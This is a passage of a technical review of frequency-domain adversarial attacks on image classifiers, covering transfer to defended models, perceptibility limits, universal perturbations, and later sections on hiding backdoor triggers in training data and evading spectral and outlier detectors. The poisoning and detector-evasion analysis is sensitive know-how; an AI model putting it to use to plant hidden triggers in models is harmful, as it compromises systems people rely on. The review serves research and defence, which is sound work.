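In white-box attacks on the adversarially trained model, the low mask raised the success rate of single-step attacks and of ten-step targeted attacks. This doesn't fit the linear argument, which implies that a mask should never help an attacker who has the gradient. A possible reason is that the allowed change was 16/255 or 32/255, and over that distance the gradient at the starting point may not predict the attack's effect well, perhaps especially in its high-frequency part. The advantage disappeared in ten-step untargeted attacks, where the unrestricted version could adjust its direction after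 each step.

The advantage also disappeared on CIFAR-10. Sharma and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained network using low-frequency masks of decreasing width, and each reduction made the attack less effective.

| Indices kept, of 32 | White-box success | Transfer from an adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 54.6% | 38.1% |
| 16 | 46.4% | 28.8% |
| 8 | 37.0% | 25.4% |
| 4 | 26.5% | 20.0% |

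The researchers conclude that 32-pixel pictures are too small to have a diverse spectrum. That may be right, but the CIFAR-10 model also had a different defence, which may simply have been better. It had been trained against the same kind of multi-step attack that the researchers then masked. Attacks transferred from an ordinary CIFAR-10 network succeeded 14.4 per cent of the time with nearly every mask. The target mislabels 12.9 per cent of unaltered pictures anyway, so these attacks hardly worked, and we can learn little about frequency from them.

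### Surviving preprocessing

Guo and colleagues tested their ResNet-50 behind each of two simple filters, JPEG compression at quality 75 and a reduction to 3 bits (eight brightness levels) per colour channel. The ordinary boundary attack made no progress against either filter. The low-frequency version reduced the average MSE to about 0.001 within 30,000 queries, even though the attacker didn't know which filter was in use.

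The boundary attack takes tiny steps, and a query is useful only if the step reaches the model. JPEG rounds away most small changes to fine detail, so the model receives the same picture and gives the same answer. Low-frequency changes get through more easily. The filters still hinder the attack, since without them the median picture had reached an MSE of 0.001 after 1,128 queries.

Sharma's experiment used more elaborate preprocessors: a trained denoiser, random resizing and padding, a mix of shifts and rotations, and a median filter. The researchers created perturbations using the adversarially trained model alone, then tested them with each preprocessor added. Against the trained denoiser, which had won the competition, low-frequency perturbations succeeded exactly as often as without it. Averaged over all four preprocessors, they succeeded much more often than unrestricted ones. However,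 people can see the low-frequency perturbations at this budget.

This gain has the most direct mechanism of the three, and it depends on what the preprocessing removes. If a filter distorted slow variations and preserved fine detail, an attacker would do better to use high frequencies.

### Does it work because the content is there?

The concentration of a picture's content in low frequencies does not seem to fully explain why attacks there work, though Guo's group reasoned that it does. If it did, the lowest frequencies should be the best place to attack. The smallest corner in their table, which ends at 3 cycles per image, holds about 48 per cent of a picture's energy by the 1/f² law, once the mean is removed, yet their attack failed there on 44 per cent of pictures. Widening the corner to 13.5 cycles adds only another 22 per cent of the energy, and the attack then never fails.

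The failure is consistent with the Fourier heat maps, which show that ordinary networks tolerate noise at the very lowest frequencies. It could also have happened because 147 coefficients leave an attacker few options. Testing a different group of 147 coefficients, just outside the smallest corner, would distinguish between the two explanations.

A model's tolerance of changes at the lowest frequencies doesn't hinder an attacker who uses a wider band. Frequencies up to 3 cycles make up only 6 per cent of the coefficients in Guo's corner of one eighth, so nearly all of that "low" band lies outside this range. The bands in the other studies are wider still.

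| Low band | Reaches | Share of coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues, smallest corner | 3 cycles | 0.1% |
| Guo and colleagues, corner of one eighth | 13.5 cycles | 1.6% |
| Li and colleagues | 27.5 cycles | 6.25% |
| Sharma and colleagues, main comparison | 63.5 cycles | 18.3% |

Yin and colleagues' ImageNet heat map stops at 31 cycles. Every point on it counts as low frequency in Sharma's main comparison, including the points where their network was fragile. A low-frequency attack can therefore succeed against a network that is robust at the lowest frequencies. Much of the apparent contradiction arises because "low" covers a twentyfold range of frequencies.

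The differences between models are harder to explain by image content. A photograph has the same content whether or not the model has a defence, yet the low-frequency mask helped transfer only to defended models. The savings in queries require only that a model's gradient be similar at neighbouring pixels, and therefore mostly smooth, whatever the cause. Content may well be one cause, since the sensitive band mostly moved with the data when Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues reversed the spectrum of the training pictures.

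### One perturbation for many pictures

Some attacks do better at high frequencies. One example is the universal perturbation, a single pattern that misleads a model on most pictures, so the attacker can compute it once and add it to any picture. In 2021, Zhang, Benz and colleagues called such patterns a strictly high-frequency phenomenon in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Through the Lens of Deep Steganography*.

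With a budget of 10/255, their unfiltered pattern changed 94.4 per cent of the predictions of the image network VGG19. A pattern with no waves below 30 cycles in either direction, which excludes every frequency in Guo's corner of one eighth or Li's subspace, still changed 90.1 per cent. On four other networks, filtering out the low frequencies lowered the success rate by 0.3 to about 8 percentage points. Forcing the pattern to be smooth reduced its success considerably. The method applies the budget before filtering, and filtering can push some pixels over it, so the comparison may slightly favour the filtered pattern.

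A universal pattern is harder to make than an ordinary perturbation because it can't exploit the nearest mistake for a particular picture and has to overpower whatever the picture contains. Photographs have strong low-frequency content, which interferes with a faint smooth pattern much more than with a fine one. The same study found that pictures with a lot of fine detail are harder to attack this way. When the researchers tried to make the network classify every picture as a red panda, they succeeded only about 40 per cent of the time for classes with repeated fine patterns, such as peacocks, and every time for the least robust classes, such as plain white washbasins.

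They also tested VGG19 on hybrid images, with the border between low and high frequencies at 10 cycles. It named the high-frequency picture 20.4 per cent of the time and the low-frequency picture 0.5 per cent. The comparison is uneven because the high part contains more than 99 per cent of the waves, including some that Li's group would call low.

The border between low and high frequencies also matters for an apparent conflict with Tsuzuku and Sato, who found universal perturbations strong at low and middle frequencies. Much of their middle range lies above 30 cycles, which counts as high here. The two findings still differ in emphasis, but both allow for universal patterns that don't use the lowest frequencies.

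### A finer division of the spectrum

Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2024) argued in *Towards a Novel Perspective on Adversarial Examples Driven by Frequency* that dividing frequencies into only "low" and "high" is too crude. They used wavelet packets, which split a picture into a smooth part and a detailed part, then split each part again, giving eight bands after three rounds. For each band, they calculated the cosine similarity between the original picture and a version altered by a gradient attack, and took low similarity to mean a large perturbation.

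Averaged over several datasets and networks, the similarity was 0.9996 in the smoothest band but 0.65 and 0.69 in two intermediate ones. The paper describes these two as the high-frequency parts of low-frequency bands, but in its conclusion as the low-frequency parts of high-frequency bands.

Cosine similarity, however, measures the perturbation *relative to the picture's energy in that band*. If the two are unrelated, the ratio of perturbation energy P to picture energy E is

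P/E = 1/cos² − 1

This gives about 0.0008 for the smoothest band and 1.4 for the least similar one. If the smoothest band holds more than about 1,700 times as much picture energy as the other, it also holds more of the perturbation. That is quite possible, because the smoothest band includes the average brightness. The measurement shows where a perturbation is strong relative to the picture, but it doesn't show where most of the perturbation's energy lies.

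Their black-box attack, which uses confidence scores and changes coefficients in chosen frequency bands, gives more direct evidence. Against a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, changing only the low band succeeded on 95.5 per cent of pictures, with 182 queries on average. The two intermediate bands, each used alone, reached 64 and 82 per cent. All three together reached 99.5 per cent with 235 queries. The low band was the best single choice, but adding the other two made the attack succeed on most of the pictures where the low band alone had failed.

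### Attacks from 2025 and 2026

Black-box attacks still commonly use the low-frequency subspace. *GSBAᴷ* (2025) draws its noise from the same sixteenth of the coefficients that Li and colleagues used. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) matches the noise's variation in each frequency band to the picture's, which requires no queries. It can also confine the resulting noise to the smooth part of a wavelet transform. This comes close to Guo's original hunch that an attacker should follow the picture's content.

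The early reductions in queries may not reproduce in full. *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies* (2025) reran Guo and others' 2019 DCT attack. On ImageNet, the attack succeeded on 86.9 per cent of pictures with about 2,112 queries, compared with the 97.8 per cent and 1,283 queries first reported, and the perturbations were about 50 per cent longer. Different networks or settings could explain some of the gap.

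The frequency band that causes errors also seems to depend on the architecture. *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* (2025) filtered attacked images and measured how accurately networks labeled them. For three transformers on CIFAR-10, unlike the study's convolutional networks, the low and middle frequencies of the attacked images were enough to cause errors. Krishnamachari and colleagues, however, had found that a Vision Transformer on ImageNet was sensitive to middle and high frequencies. The two studies' datasets and measurements differ too much to decide between their results. The transformer designs also date from 2020 and 2021, so neither result is a safe guide to newer encoders.

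Several recent attacks designed to transfer change an image generator's compressed internal code, or latent, instead of the pixels. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) finds that the resulting perturbations are concentrated near zero frequency, much more than those of pixel attacks, and connects this with their strong transfer between architectures. But the generator's decoder makes any change smooth and may also make changes that resemble real objects, so the low frequencies could be a side effect rather than the reason they transfer. *IDATA* (2026) makes a better comparison, between changing the whole latent and changing only its low-frequency part, and reports that the restricted version offers a better balance between transfer and visibility. However, frequencies in the latent don't correspond exactly to frequencies in the finished picture.

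Other researchers have turned to high frequencies. *Disrupting Semantic and Abstract Features for Better Adversarial Transferability* (2025) argues that attacks should disrupt high-frequency information as well, since earlier ones had concentrated on low frequencies. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via High-Frequency Augmentation and Hierarchical-Gradient Fusion* (2025) amplifies an image's high frequencies while computing the attack. Its stated reason is that adversarially trained models are more robust when they process low-frequency information. This and the seemingly opposite finding by Sharma and colleagues can both be true, because a model may rely on low frequencies for its correct answers and still be easy to mislead by changing them. Amplifying fine detail in the input also doesn't necessarily make the resulting perturbation high-frequency.

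No study of these attacks repeats Sharma's control with four masks of equal size on a current defended classifier, so the evidence for the transfer advantage comes from tests on defences from 2017. In September 2026, *Frame the adversary* (2026) still called it an open question whether attacks should rely on particular frequencies at all. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) tested models that read images and text, and found low-frequency, high-frequency and unrestricted attacks all highly effective.

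## Can a low-frequency change stay invisible to people?

A low-frequency perturbation looks like faint blotches or patches of tint, which people often notice more easily than fine noise within the same budget. This depends on how far away they are and on what surrounds the change in the picture.

### Contrast sensitivity

The threshold of a wave is the smallest difference between its light and dark parts that a person can see. Contrast sensitivity is the inverse of the threshold. It peaks at middle frequencies, measured in cycles per degree, and falls at lower and higher frequencies. Fine waves are hard to see because the eye's optics blur them. Very broad waves are hard to see because cells in the retina respond mainly to differences between neighbouring areas, which are almost equally bright in a broad wave.

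Deng and Karam (2020), in *Frequency-Tuned Universal Adversarial Attacks*, use a formula that Albert Ahumada and Heidi Peterson published in 1992 for image compression. For a horizontal or vertical wave of frequency f, the threshold T is

log₁₀ T = log₁₀ T₀ + K (log₁₀ f − log₁₀ f₀)²

where T₀ is the lowest threshold and f₀ the frequency at which it occurs. On a mid-grey background, with the screen that Deng and Karam assume, f₀ comes to 5.4 cycles per degree and K to about 2.9. Diagonal waves have thresholds up to 1.4 times higher.

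A 224-pixel picture about 10.5 cm wide, viewed from 60 cm, fills 10 degrees of vision. A wave with 14 cycles per image then has 1.4 cycles per degree, well below the peak. The next table applies the formula to this wave and to one four times finer at increasing viewing distances. Thresholds are multiples of the lowest one, so a larger number means the wave is harder to see.

| Picture fills | 14 cycles per image | Threshold | 56 cycles per image | Threshold |
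|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 degrees | 1.4 per degree | 10 | 5.6 per degree | 1.0 |
| 5 degrees | 2.8 per degree | 1.7 | 11.2 per degree | 1.9 |
| 2.5 degrees | 5.6 per degree | 1.0 | 22.4 per degree | 12 |

Up close, the finer wave is ten times easier to see. At twice the distance the two are about equally visible, and at four times the distance the broad wave is much easier to see. A perturbation that is invisible in a thumbnail can therefore show when someone enlarges the picture, and a very broad wave that shows in the thumbnail can disappear.

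The threshold of 10 in the first row is the least certain. Deng and Karam use the formula only down to about 2 cycles per degree, and a wave that fills a whole picture is usually easier to see than a small patch of the same wave.

### Why one limit per pixel fits badly

Deng and Karam's visibility thresholds are for the 64 DCT patterns of an 8-by-8 block, seen from 60 cm. When the thresholds are converted to pixel values, a pattern at 6.2 cycles per degree becomes visible when its peaks change a pixel by about 0.7 of a grey level (of the 255 steps from black to white). The finest diagonal pattern, at about 20 cycles per degree, becomes visible at 8.6 grey levels. A budget of 4/255 therefore allows a change almost six times the threshold for the first pattern, but less than half the threshold for the second.

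No single limit on the size of a change works for both middle-frequency and fine changes. A limit low enough to hide the most visible pattern would also rule out fine changes that nobody could see, while raising it to allow them would make middle-frequency changes visible. A limit on the l2 norm has the same problem.

### Masking

Gravel or foliage can hide a change that would be obvious in a clear sky, an effect vision scientists call masking. If a texture already varies by 50 grey levels, another 5 make it only slightly rougher, but in a smooth sky those 5 levels are the only pattern. A texture hides a change best when the two have similar frequencies and directions.

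Luo, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Frequency-driven Imperceptible Adversarial Attack on Semantic Similarity*, give the example of a photograph with dense bubbles in one part and a smooth background in another. Perturbations are much harder to see among the bubbles.

Wang, Feng and colleagues (2020), in *Perception Improvement for Free*, set a separate limit J for each pixel, using a model from video coding:

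J = M + A − 0.3 · min(M, A)

M is the amount of change that nearby texture can hide, which the model estimates from the strongest change in brightness in any of four directions. A is the amount that local brightness can hide. It is 17 grey levels in black areas, 6 in white areas, and smallest near mid-grey. The two effects overlap, so the model adds them and subtracts part of the smaller one. For example, if texture can hide 10 levels and brightness 5, the limit is 13.5. On a plain grey wall, M is zero, so the limit is only a few levels.

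Masking hides fine perturbations better than broad ones, because an attacker can put fine changes in the busy parts of a picture. A broad perturbation extends across much of the picture, so some of it will usually cross a smooth area, where it is easier to see.

### Visible at 16/255, invisible at 4/255

Sharma and colleagues could see their low-frequency perturbations at 16/255 with every mask that kept 128 or fewer indices per axis, though the changes didn't alter what the pictures seemed to show. The visibility of these perturbations contradicts the common assumption that any perturbation within a small enough limit per pixel must be invisible.

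Maiya and colleagues, by contrast, found low-frequency perturbations imperceptible on ImageNet and TinyImageNet with a budget of 4/255. Both groups relied on their own inspection of example images and did not test viewers.

The two studies also used different frequency bands. Sharma's mask of 128 indices on a 299-pixel picture covers the equivalent of about 12 of the 64 patterns in a block. Maiya's low band contains 33 of the 64 patterns and reaches 98 cycles per image along one axis of a 224-pixel picture, so it includes a good deal of fine detail.

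We can estimate how much each difference matters. Suppose a perturbation moves every pixel by the full budget ε and spreads its energy evenly over n of the 64 patterns. The energy in a block is 64ε², so each coefficient has a typical size of

ε √(64/n)

Deng and Karam's lowest threshold for a coefficient on a plain mid-grey background is about 3.2, and that coefficient's pattern falls within both groups' low bands.

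| Perturbation | Typical coefficient | Multiple of the lowest threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Maiya's low band at 4/255 | 5.6 | 1.8 |
| Maiya's low band at 16/255 | 22 | 7 |
| Sharma's low band at 16/255 | 37 | 12 |

Raising the budget from 4/255 to 16/255 multiplies the coefficients by 4, and narrowing the band multiplies them by another 1.7. At 4/255, 13 of Maiya's 33 patterns stay below their visibility thresholds, and the other 20 exceed theirs by less than a factor of two, so ordinary texture could plausibly hide them. At 16/255, all 33 exceed their thresholds. The calculation is rough because it assumes the same screen and viewing distance for both studies, but **the budget accounts for most of the difference between the two findings**.

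The frequency band affects visibility even when the budget is the same. Sharma's group judged unrestricted perturbations imperceptible at 16/255 and even at 32/255, while low-frequency ones were visible at 16/255.

Their verdict on the unrestricted perturbations may be too generous, though. Wang, Feng and colleagues asked volunteers to rate pictures altered by the same kind of momentum attack, with a slightly smaller budget of 14/255. The pictures scored an average of 2.12 out of 5, where 2 means poor quality with disturbing flaws. The volunteers saw each altered picture next to the original, which makes changes easier to spot.

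### Limits based on what people notice

Deng and Karam replaced the per-pixel limit with a limit for each of the 64 coefficients, set at twice its threshold, or just-noticeable difference. They computed each universal perturbation under these limits from 10,000 ImageNet pictures and tested it on 50,000 others. For a ResNet-50, an ordinary universal perturbation with a per-pixel limit of 10/255 changed 84.2 per cent of predictions.

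| Patterns used | Predictions changed |
|---|---|
| Middle | 84.9% |
| Middle and high | 91.7% |
| All | 93.6% |

The researchers describe the middle-and-high version as nearly imperceptible and the version with all patterns as about as visible as the ordinary perturbation. Adding the lowest ten patterns therefore gained 1.9 percentage points but made the change clearly more visible. This fits the earlier finding that universal perturbations work well without low frequencies.

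These low-frequency changes produced patches of colour even though they stayed within the limits, possibly because the model treats each block separately. A slow wave that spans several blocks appears in each of them mainly as a shift in average brightness, so no threshold applies to the wave as a whole.

Much of the increase in success rates probably comes from allowing larger changes where people are less likely to see them, so it doesn't mean that the attack uses its budget more efficiently. If every coefficient reached its limit, the typical change to a pixel would be 23.5/255, more than twice the ordinary budget. The actual changes were smaller because many of the fine coefficients stayed below their limits.

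### What ten volunteers saw

To test their limits on image changes, Wang and colleagues asked ten volunteers to rate 50 pictures from each version of each attack. The volunteers saw each altered picture beside its original for two seconds. One version used the pixel limits J, and another used just-noticeable differences for DCT coefficients. The researchers adjusted the strength of each attack so that its average success across six networks was about the same as, or slightly higher than, that of the ordinary version.

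| Attack | Uniform limit | Pixel limits | Frequency limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single step | 1.79 | 2.88 | 3.79 |
| With momentum | 2.12 | 3.17 | 3.80 |
| With randomly transformed inputs | 2.15 | 3.15 | 3.58 |

Frequency limits made the pictures look much better, but people could still see distortion. A score of 4 means slight distortion and 5 means almost no perceptible distortion, and no version averaged as high as 4. The paper nevertheless calls the changes in the frequency-limited pictures almost imperceptible.

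The paper also describes the improvement as having no drawback, which is true only on average. For the attack with randomly transformed inputs, frequency limits lowered success from 67 to 55 per cent on the three ordinarily trained networks and raised it from 32 to 46 per cent on the three adversarially trained ones. An attacker would therefore do worse with the limits against a target that has no defence. The frequency version also uses the size of the gradient as well as its sign, so the limits may not explain the whole difference.

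In a second comparison, which involved no volunteers, the researchers weakened the ordinary attacks until their automatic quality score matched that of the frequency versions. The frequency versions then succeeded 10 to 13 percentage points more often.

### Keeping the low band fixed

Luo and colleagues penalised any change to the low frequencies. Their method uses a Haar wavelet, which divides a picture into squares of 2 by 2 pixels. The average of each square forms the low band, and the differences between its pixels form the high bands. A perturbation must add up to zero in every square to leave the low band unchanged. For example, it can brighten two pixels by 3 levels each and darken the other two by 3.

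In white-box tests on ImageNet, the penalty hardly weakened the attack.

| | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 98.56% | 98.01% |
| Change in the low band | 1.05 | 0.06 |
| Fréchet Inception Distance | 4.63 | 3.90 |

The last row compares how an image-recognition network responds to the original and altered pictures, and lower is better. Luo and colleagues treat it as a substitute for human judgement. The fall in the middle row shows only that the penalty worked, because that row measures almost exactly what the penalty reduces.

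The largest change to any pixel was about 3/255 in both versions, so the small size of these perturbations may hide them as much as their frequency does. Viewing distance also matters. In a 224-pixel picture, the high bands start at roughly 56 cycles per image. When the picture fills 10 degrees of the viewer's visual field, that is 5.6 cycles per degree, right at the peak of human sensitivity. The constraint keeps changes in a range that people see poorly only when they view the picture from farther away.

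Sui, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Reconstruction Distortion of Learned Image Compression with Imperceptible Perturbations*, applied a similar idea to neural networks that compress pictures. Their attack makes the decompressed picture unrecognisable, while a penalty is meant to protect the lower half of the DCT frequencies. They measured visibility with a structural similarity score, which is 1 for identical pictures. The penalty raised the score from 0.83 to 0.91 at a budget of 32/255, and from 0.68 to 0.83 at 64/255. They don't report how much damage the attack did without the penalty, so the penalty's effect on the attack's strength is unknown.

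Their claim of near-invisibility is doubtful. Even with the penalty, the signal-to-noise ratio they report at the smaller budget implies a typical change of about 19/255 per pixel value. Wang's volunteers gave poor ratings to pictures in which no pixel had changed by more than 14/255. A structural score can show that one version is closer to the original than another, but not that people would fail to notice the change.

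### Low and middle bands in photographs of faces

An attack that avoids low frequencies is less resistant to compression. In *Low-Mid Adversarial Perturbation against Unauthorized Face Recognition System*, Zhang, Yi and colleagues (2022) wanted to let people alter their own photographs so that a face recognition system can't match them. These alterations needed to resist compression because websites usually compress uploaded pictures with JPEG.

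Removing one DCT index at a time showed that a recognition system relied most on indices up to about 20 (10 cycles per image) and still made considerable use of indices 20 to 40. JPEG compression mainly weakened perturbations above index 50, so an attack could also use the middle band.

One method changes the model that generates the perturbation instead of masking the perturbation. A network with strong adversarial training produced mostly low-frequency perturbations, and one with light adversarial training added middle frequencies. On a standard set of face photographs, with a perturbation limit of 16/255, perturbations from the first network alone prevented 77.1 per cent of matches, and those made with both networks prevented 96.9 per cent. After JPEG compression at quality 50, the figures were 76.0 and 95.9 per cent. Some of the gain may come from using two networks, since attacks built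 on several models often transfer better regardless of their frequencies.

Making the perturbation less visible by halving the budget was expensive. These are averages over nine recognition systems, for the strongest attack they tested:

| Budget | Low frequencies | Low and middle |
|---|---|---|
| 16/255 | 59% | 88% |
| 8/255 | 14% | 43% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude from example pictures that even the larger budget interferes very little with what people see. They also report structural similarity scores well above 0.8, a level that earlier work treats as high quality, but they didn't test viewers. Sharma's group could see low-frequency changes at the same budget, and smooth surfaces such as skin do little to hide them. But someone protecting their own photograph might accept a visible change as long as friends still recognise the face.

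### Following the picture's own spectrum

Another compromise is to give the perturbation the same spectrum as the picture. The hard-label attack from 2026 does this by matching its noise to the picture's variation in each band. A perturbation with a twentieth of the picture's amplitude at every frequency, for example, is strongest at the frequencies where the picture is strongest, which resembles masking. For most photographs, much of the perturbation's energy is therefore in the low frequencies.

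The weakness of this approach is that a spectrum doesn't record where in the picture each wave is strong. In a photograph with grass in the lower half and clear sky in the upper half, nearly all the fine detail is in the grass. Noise with the same spectrum and random phases spreads its fine detail over both halves, so only the noise over the grass is hidden. To use masking properly, an attacker has to adapt the perturbation to each part of the picture, as the pixel limits of Wang and colleagues do.

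## Where in the spectrum can a backdoor trigger be hidden?

A backdoor trigger can lie at frequencies that carry no information about the subject of the picture, or that an ordinary model nearly ignores, because the attacker teaches the model to respond to it. An attacker who perturbs pictures for an already trained model has to exploit what that model has learned.

The trigger must be consistent enough from picture to picture for the model to learn it, and faint enough that neither people nor detectors find it. Studies usually report the poisoning rate (the share of training pictures with the trigger), the success rate (the share of triggered test pictures that get the attacker's label) and accuracy on clean pictures. If clean accuracy drops much, the victim may reject the model.

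### A small shift against natural variation

Suppose the attacker adds a fixed amount t to one DCT coefficient of every poisoned picture. In clean pictures, this coefficient varies around zero with standard deviation σ. How well the coefficient separates triggered pictures from clean ones depends on the ratio

t / σ

In photographs that follow the 1/f² law, σ falls as 1/f, so the ratio of a fixed shift to σ rises in proportion to frequency. If the variation follows a bell curve and the shift is half of σ at 2 cycles per image, the best threshold sorts triggered and clean pictures correctly 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. At 14 cycles per image, the same shift is 3.5 times σ, and the best threshold is correct 96 per cent of the time.

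The earlier argument about variance and model weights also applies to a backdoor trigger, for a detector as well as for the model. A small trigger is easy for the model to learn and for the detector to find at high frequencies, but at low frequencies natural differences in lighting and background mask it.

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Attack through Frequency Domain*, tested how a trigger's frequency affects learning. Their attack, FTrojan, adds the same few waves to every poisoned picture. In CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a collection of German road signs, they poisoned 5 per cent of the training pictures and varied the trigger's frequency while keeping its strength constant.

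| Cycles per image, each direction | GTSRB success | CIFAR-10 success | CIFAR-10 clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 44.7% | 70.9% | 84.6% |
| 4 | 77.1% | 13.7% | 82.8% |
| 6 | 96.7% | 90.4% | 86.4% |
| 10 | 95.2% | 99.7% | 86.0% |
| 14 | 98.7% | 99.9% | 87.0% |

The first two rows are too erratic for the individual figures to mean much, but triggers at 6 cycles and above clearly did better. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 87.1 per cent without a backdoor, and the low-frequency triggers lowered it more than the others did. This makes sense if ordinary broad waves in clean images sometimes activate the backdoor.

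Making a trigger fainter mainly means the network takes longer to learn it. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Invisible Backdoor Attacks in the Frequency Domain against Deep Neural Networks*, hid a watermark-like pattern in the Fourier transform of 10 per cent of the MNIST digits. The network learned the strongest version in 3 passes through the data and a version one tenth as strong in 48. Both versions succeeded more than 98 per cent of the time.

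An attacker can also avoid natural variation by overwriting a coefficient with a fixed value c, which makes the coefficient the same in every poisoned picture, whatever its frequency. The average squared change to the coefficient is then σ² + c², and σ² is 49 times as large at 2 cycles as at 14. Overwriting low frequencies therefore makes the trigger easier to learn but changes the picture much more.

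### The traces that common triggers leave

Early triggers were mostly designed to look harmless in the picture itself. In *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers*, Zeng, Park and colleagues (2021) used the DCT to examine eight of them, including a white square, a watermark, a faintly blended cartoon and a facial expression produced by an image generator. All eight added strong high-frequency content.

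Small patches stand out at high frequencies because of their size. A bright square a few pixels wide has a nearly flat spectrum up to waves about as fine as the square, whereas the spectrum of the photograph around it weakens steadily as frequency rises. Image generators also leave traces in the spectrum when they enlarge a coarse picture into a fine one.

Zeng's group says blending leaves traces because mixing two unrelated pictures makes neighbouring pixels differ more. That can't be the whole reason, since if two unrelated photographs follow the 1/f² law, their sum does too. The blended picture here was a Hello Kitty cartoon, and line art has more fine detail than a photograph.

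To detect the traces, the researchers trained a classifier on the DCT coefficients of clean pictures and of pictures they had altered with random blocks, noise, shadows or a faint second picture. Although the training data contained no real triggers, the classifier detected an average of 98.5 per cent of triggered pictures across 20 combinations of trigger and dataset. On CIFAR-10, a similar classifier that used pixels detected only 0 to 72 per cent, depending on the trigger.

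False alarms limit how useful this detector would be in practice. Half of the test pictures were clean, so the reported accuracies imply that the detector wrongly flagged about 2.3 per cent of clean pictures on CIFAR-10 and 12 per cent on GTSRB. If 1 in 100 incoming pictures carried a trigger, about 70 per cent of alarms would be false on CIFAR-10 and more than 90 per cent on GTSRB.

The detector's accuracy also depends on which clean pictures it was trained on. When trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on road signs, it still caught nearly every trigger but flagged 63 per cent of the clean signs. Fine-tuning it on 100 clean signs and altered copies of them reduced the false alarms to 17 per cent, but also lowered its detection rate for the blended cartoon from 96 to 46 per cent.

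### Smoothing the trace away

Zeng and colleagues showed that the traces make triggers detectable, then looked for a trigger without them. Simply blurring random patches and photographs to use as triggers worked poorly. With a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training pictures poisoned, these triggers succeeded 75.5 per cent of the time on average, and clean accuracy fell from 85.5 to 76.3 per cent.

A better trigger was a smooth pattern computed from the gradients of a clean model, with the fine detail filtered out after each step. It succeeded 97.3 per cent of the time and left accuracy on clean images at 84.5 per cent. Its spectrum resembled that of an ordinary photograph.

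The poisoned model reached about 95 per cent attack success within one pass through the data, when its training accuracy on the normal task was still below 30 per cent. But the trigger is also a universal perturbation designed to mislead a clean model, so some of its success may not depend on poisoning.

The detector was built on the assumption that a planted pattern adds fine detail, but smooth triggers do not. After fine-tuning on one blurred pattern, it recognised that pattern but not others. Fine-tuning it on the computed pattern worked better. It then classified pictures with and without that trigger correctly 82.5 per cent of the time and found 89.4 per cent of pictures with blurred triggers it had never seen. With this detector in place, the computed trigger's success rate fell to just under 20 per cent. Smooth triggers are therefore harder to detect, but they can still be detected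 if the defender has examples of similar ones.

They also tested Meta Neural Analysis, which inspects a whole model and predicts whether it contains a backdoor. Its AUC was 0.08. The AUC is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is chance. The detector did respond to the smooth backdoor, but it usually scored backdoored models as less suspicious than clean ones. When the researchers included smooth triggers in its training, the AUC rose to 0.69.

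### A few well-chosen waves

FTrojan instead hides its trigger in the middle and high frequencies. In its standard form, it adds one wave from each range to the two colour channels of every 32-by-32-pixel block. It leaves brightness unchanged because people are less sensitive to fine changes in colour than in brightness.

In *Check Your Other Door! Creating Backdoor Attacks in the Frequency Domain*, Hammoud and Ghanem (2021) objected that this choice of frequencies was arbitrary. They trained a clean model, drew its Fourier heat map, and overwrote the frequencies the model was most sensitive to. In the next table, a clean model's accuracy is in brackets.

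| Dataset | FTrojan, 5% poisoned: clean accuracy | Success | Hammoud and Ghanem, 1% poisoned: clean accuracy | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.4% (99.4%) | 99.9% | – | – |
| GTSRB | 96.6% (97.2%) | 99.3% | 97.3% (97.1%) | 98.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.1% (87.1%) | 99.97% | 94.4% (93.9%) | 99.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | – | – | 76.1% (76.0%) | 99.0% |
| ImageNet | 78.6% (79.6%) | 99.4% | 67.1% (67.5%) | 87.7% |
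| PubFig (faces) | 88.6% (89.5%) | 99.8% | – | – |

The two halves of the table aren't directly comparable, since the networks differ and FTrojan's ImageNet test used only 16 classes. Both attacks can work with fewer poisoned pictures. On CIFAR-10, FTrojan often succeeded at a poisoning rate of 0.1 per cent, while Hammoud and Ghanem's attack almost never worked at that rate but reached a 72 per cent success rate when the poisoning rate was 0.2 per cent.

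To test whether the heat map helps, Hammoud and Ghanem compared their ImageNet trigger with two triggers at random frequencies that changed the pictures by about the same amount. With 1 per cent of the pictures poisoned, the trigger at the sensitive frequencies succeeded 88 per cent of the time, while the random ones succeeded 54 and 57 per cent of the time. They attribute this to the model already using the sensitive frequencies, which makes a trigger there easy to learn.

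Results were less consistent for triggers at the *least* sensitive frequencies. One such trigger succeeded 0.3 per cent of the time with 1 per cent of the pictures poisoned, but 93 per cent with 2 per cent poisoned. An attacker can therefore train a model to respond to a frequency to which an ordinary model is insensitive. However, that trigger typically changed pixel values by 7/255, compared with about 1/255 for triggers at the sensitive frequencies.

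The triggers also left marks in the poisoned models' heat maps. Triggers placed at the least sensitive frequencies caused a large rise in sensitivity, and those placed at random frequencies caused scattered spots where the trigger lay. Triggers at frequencies that were already sensitive left only mild traces. A defender could look for such marks without seeing a triggered picture.

### Why a generic outlier detector missed FTrojan

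Zeng and colleagues' detector found nearly all the high-frequency triggers they tried. But when Wang and colleagues ranked training pictures by how unusual their frequency content was, only 5 to 6 per cent of the top-ranked pictures were poisoned. Random picking would do about as well, since 5 per cent of the whole training set was poisoned. They got similar results with three standard outlier detectors.

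The two findings are compatible because a trigger can stand out at its own frequency and still be hard to detect in a total taken over all frequencies. A colour image from CIFAR-10 has 3,072 coefficients, and standard FTrojan changes four of them. Suppose it shifts each of the four by 5 standard deviations, which would be obvious to anyone who checked those coefficients. A simple outlier score divides every coefficient by its standard deviation, squares the results and adds them up.

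If the coefficients were independent and followed a bell curve, clean pictures would score 3,072 on average, with a spread of about 78. The trigger adds 100 to the score, which is only 1.3 times the spread. Many clean pictures with unusually rich texture would score higher. The detector relies on poisoned pictures being unusual as a whole, but FTrojan makes a picture unusual in only a few places.

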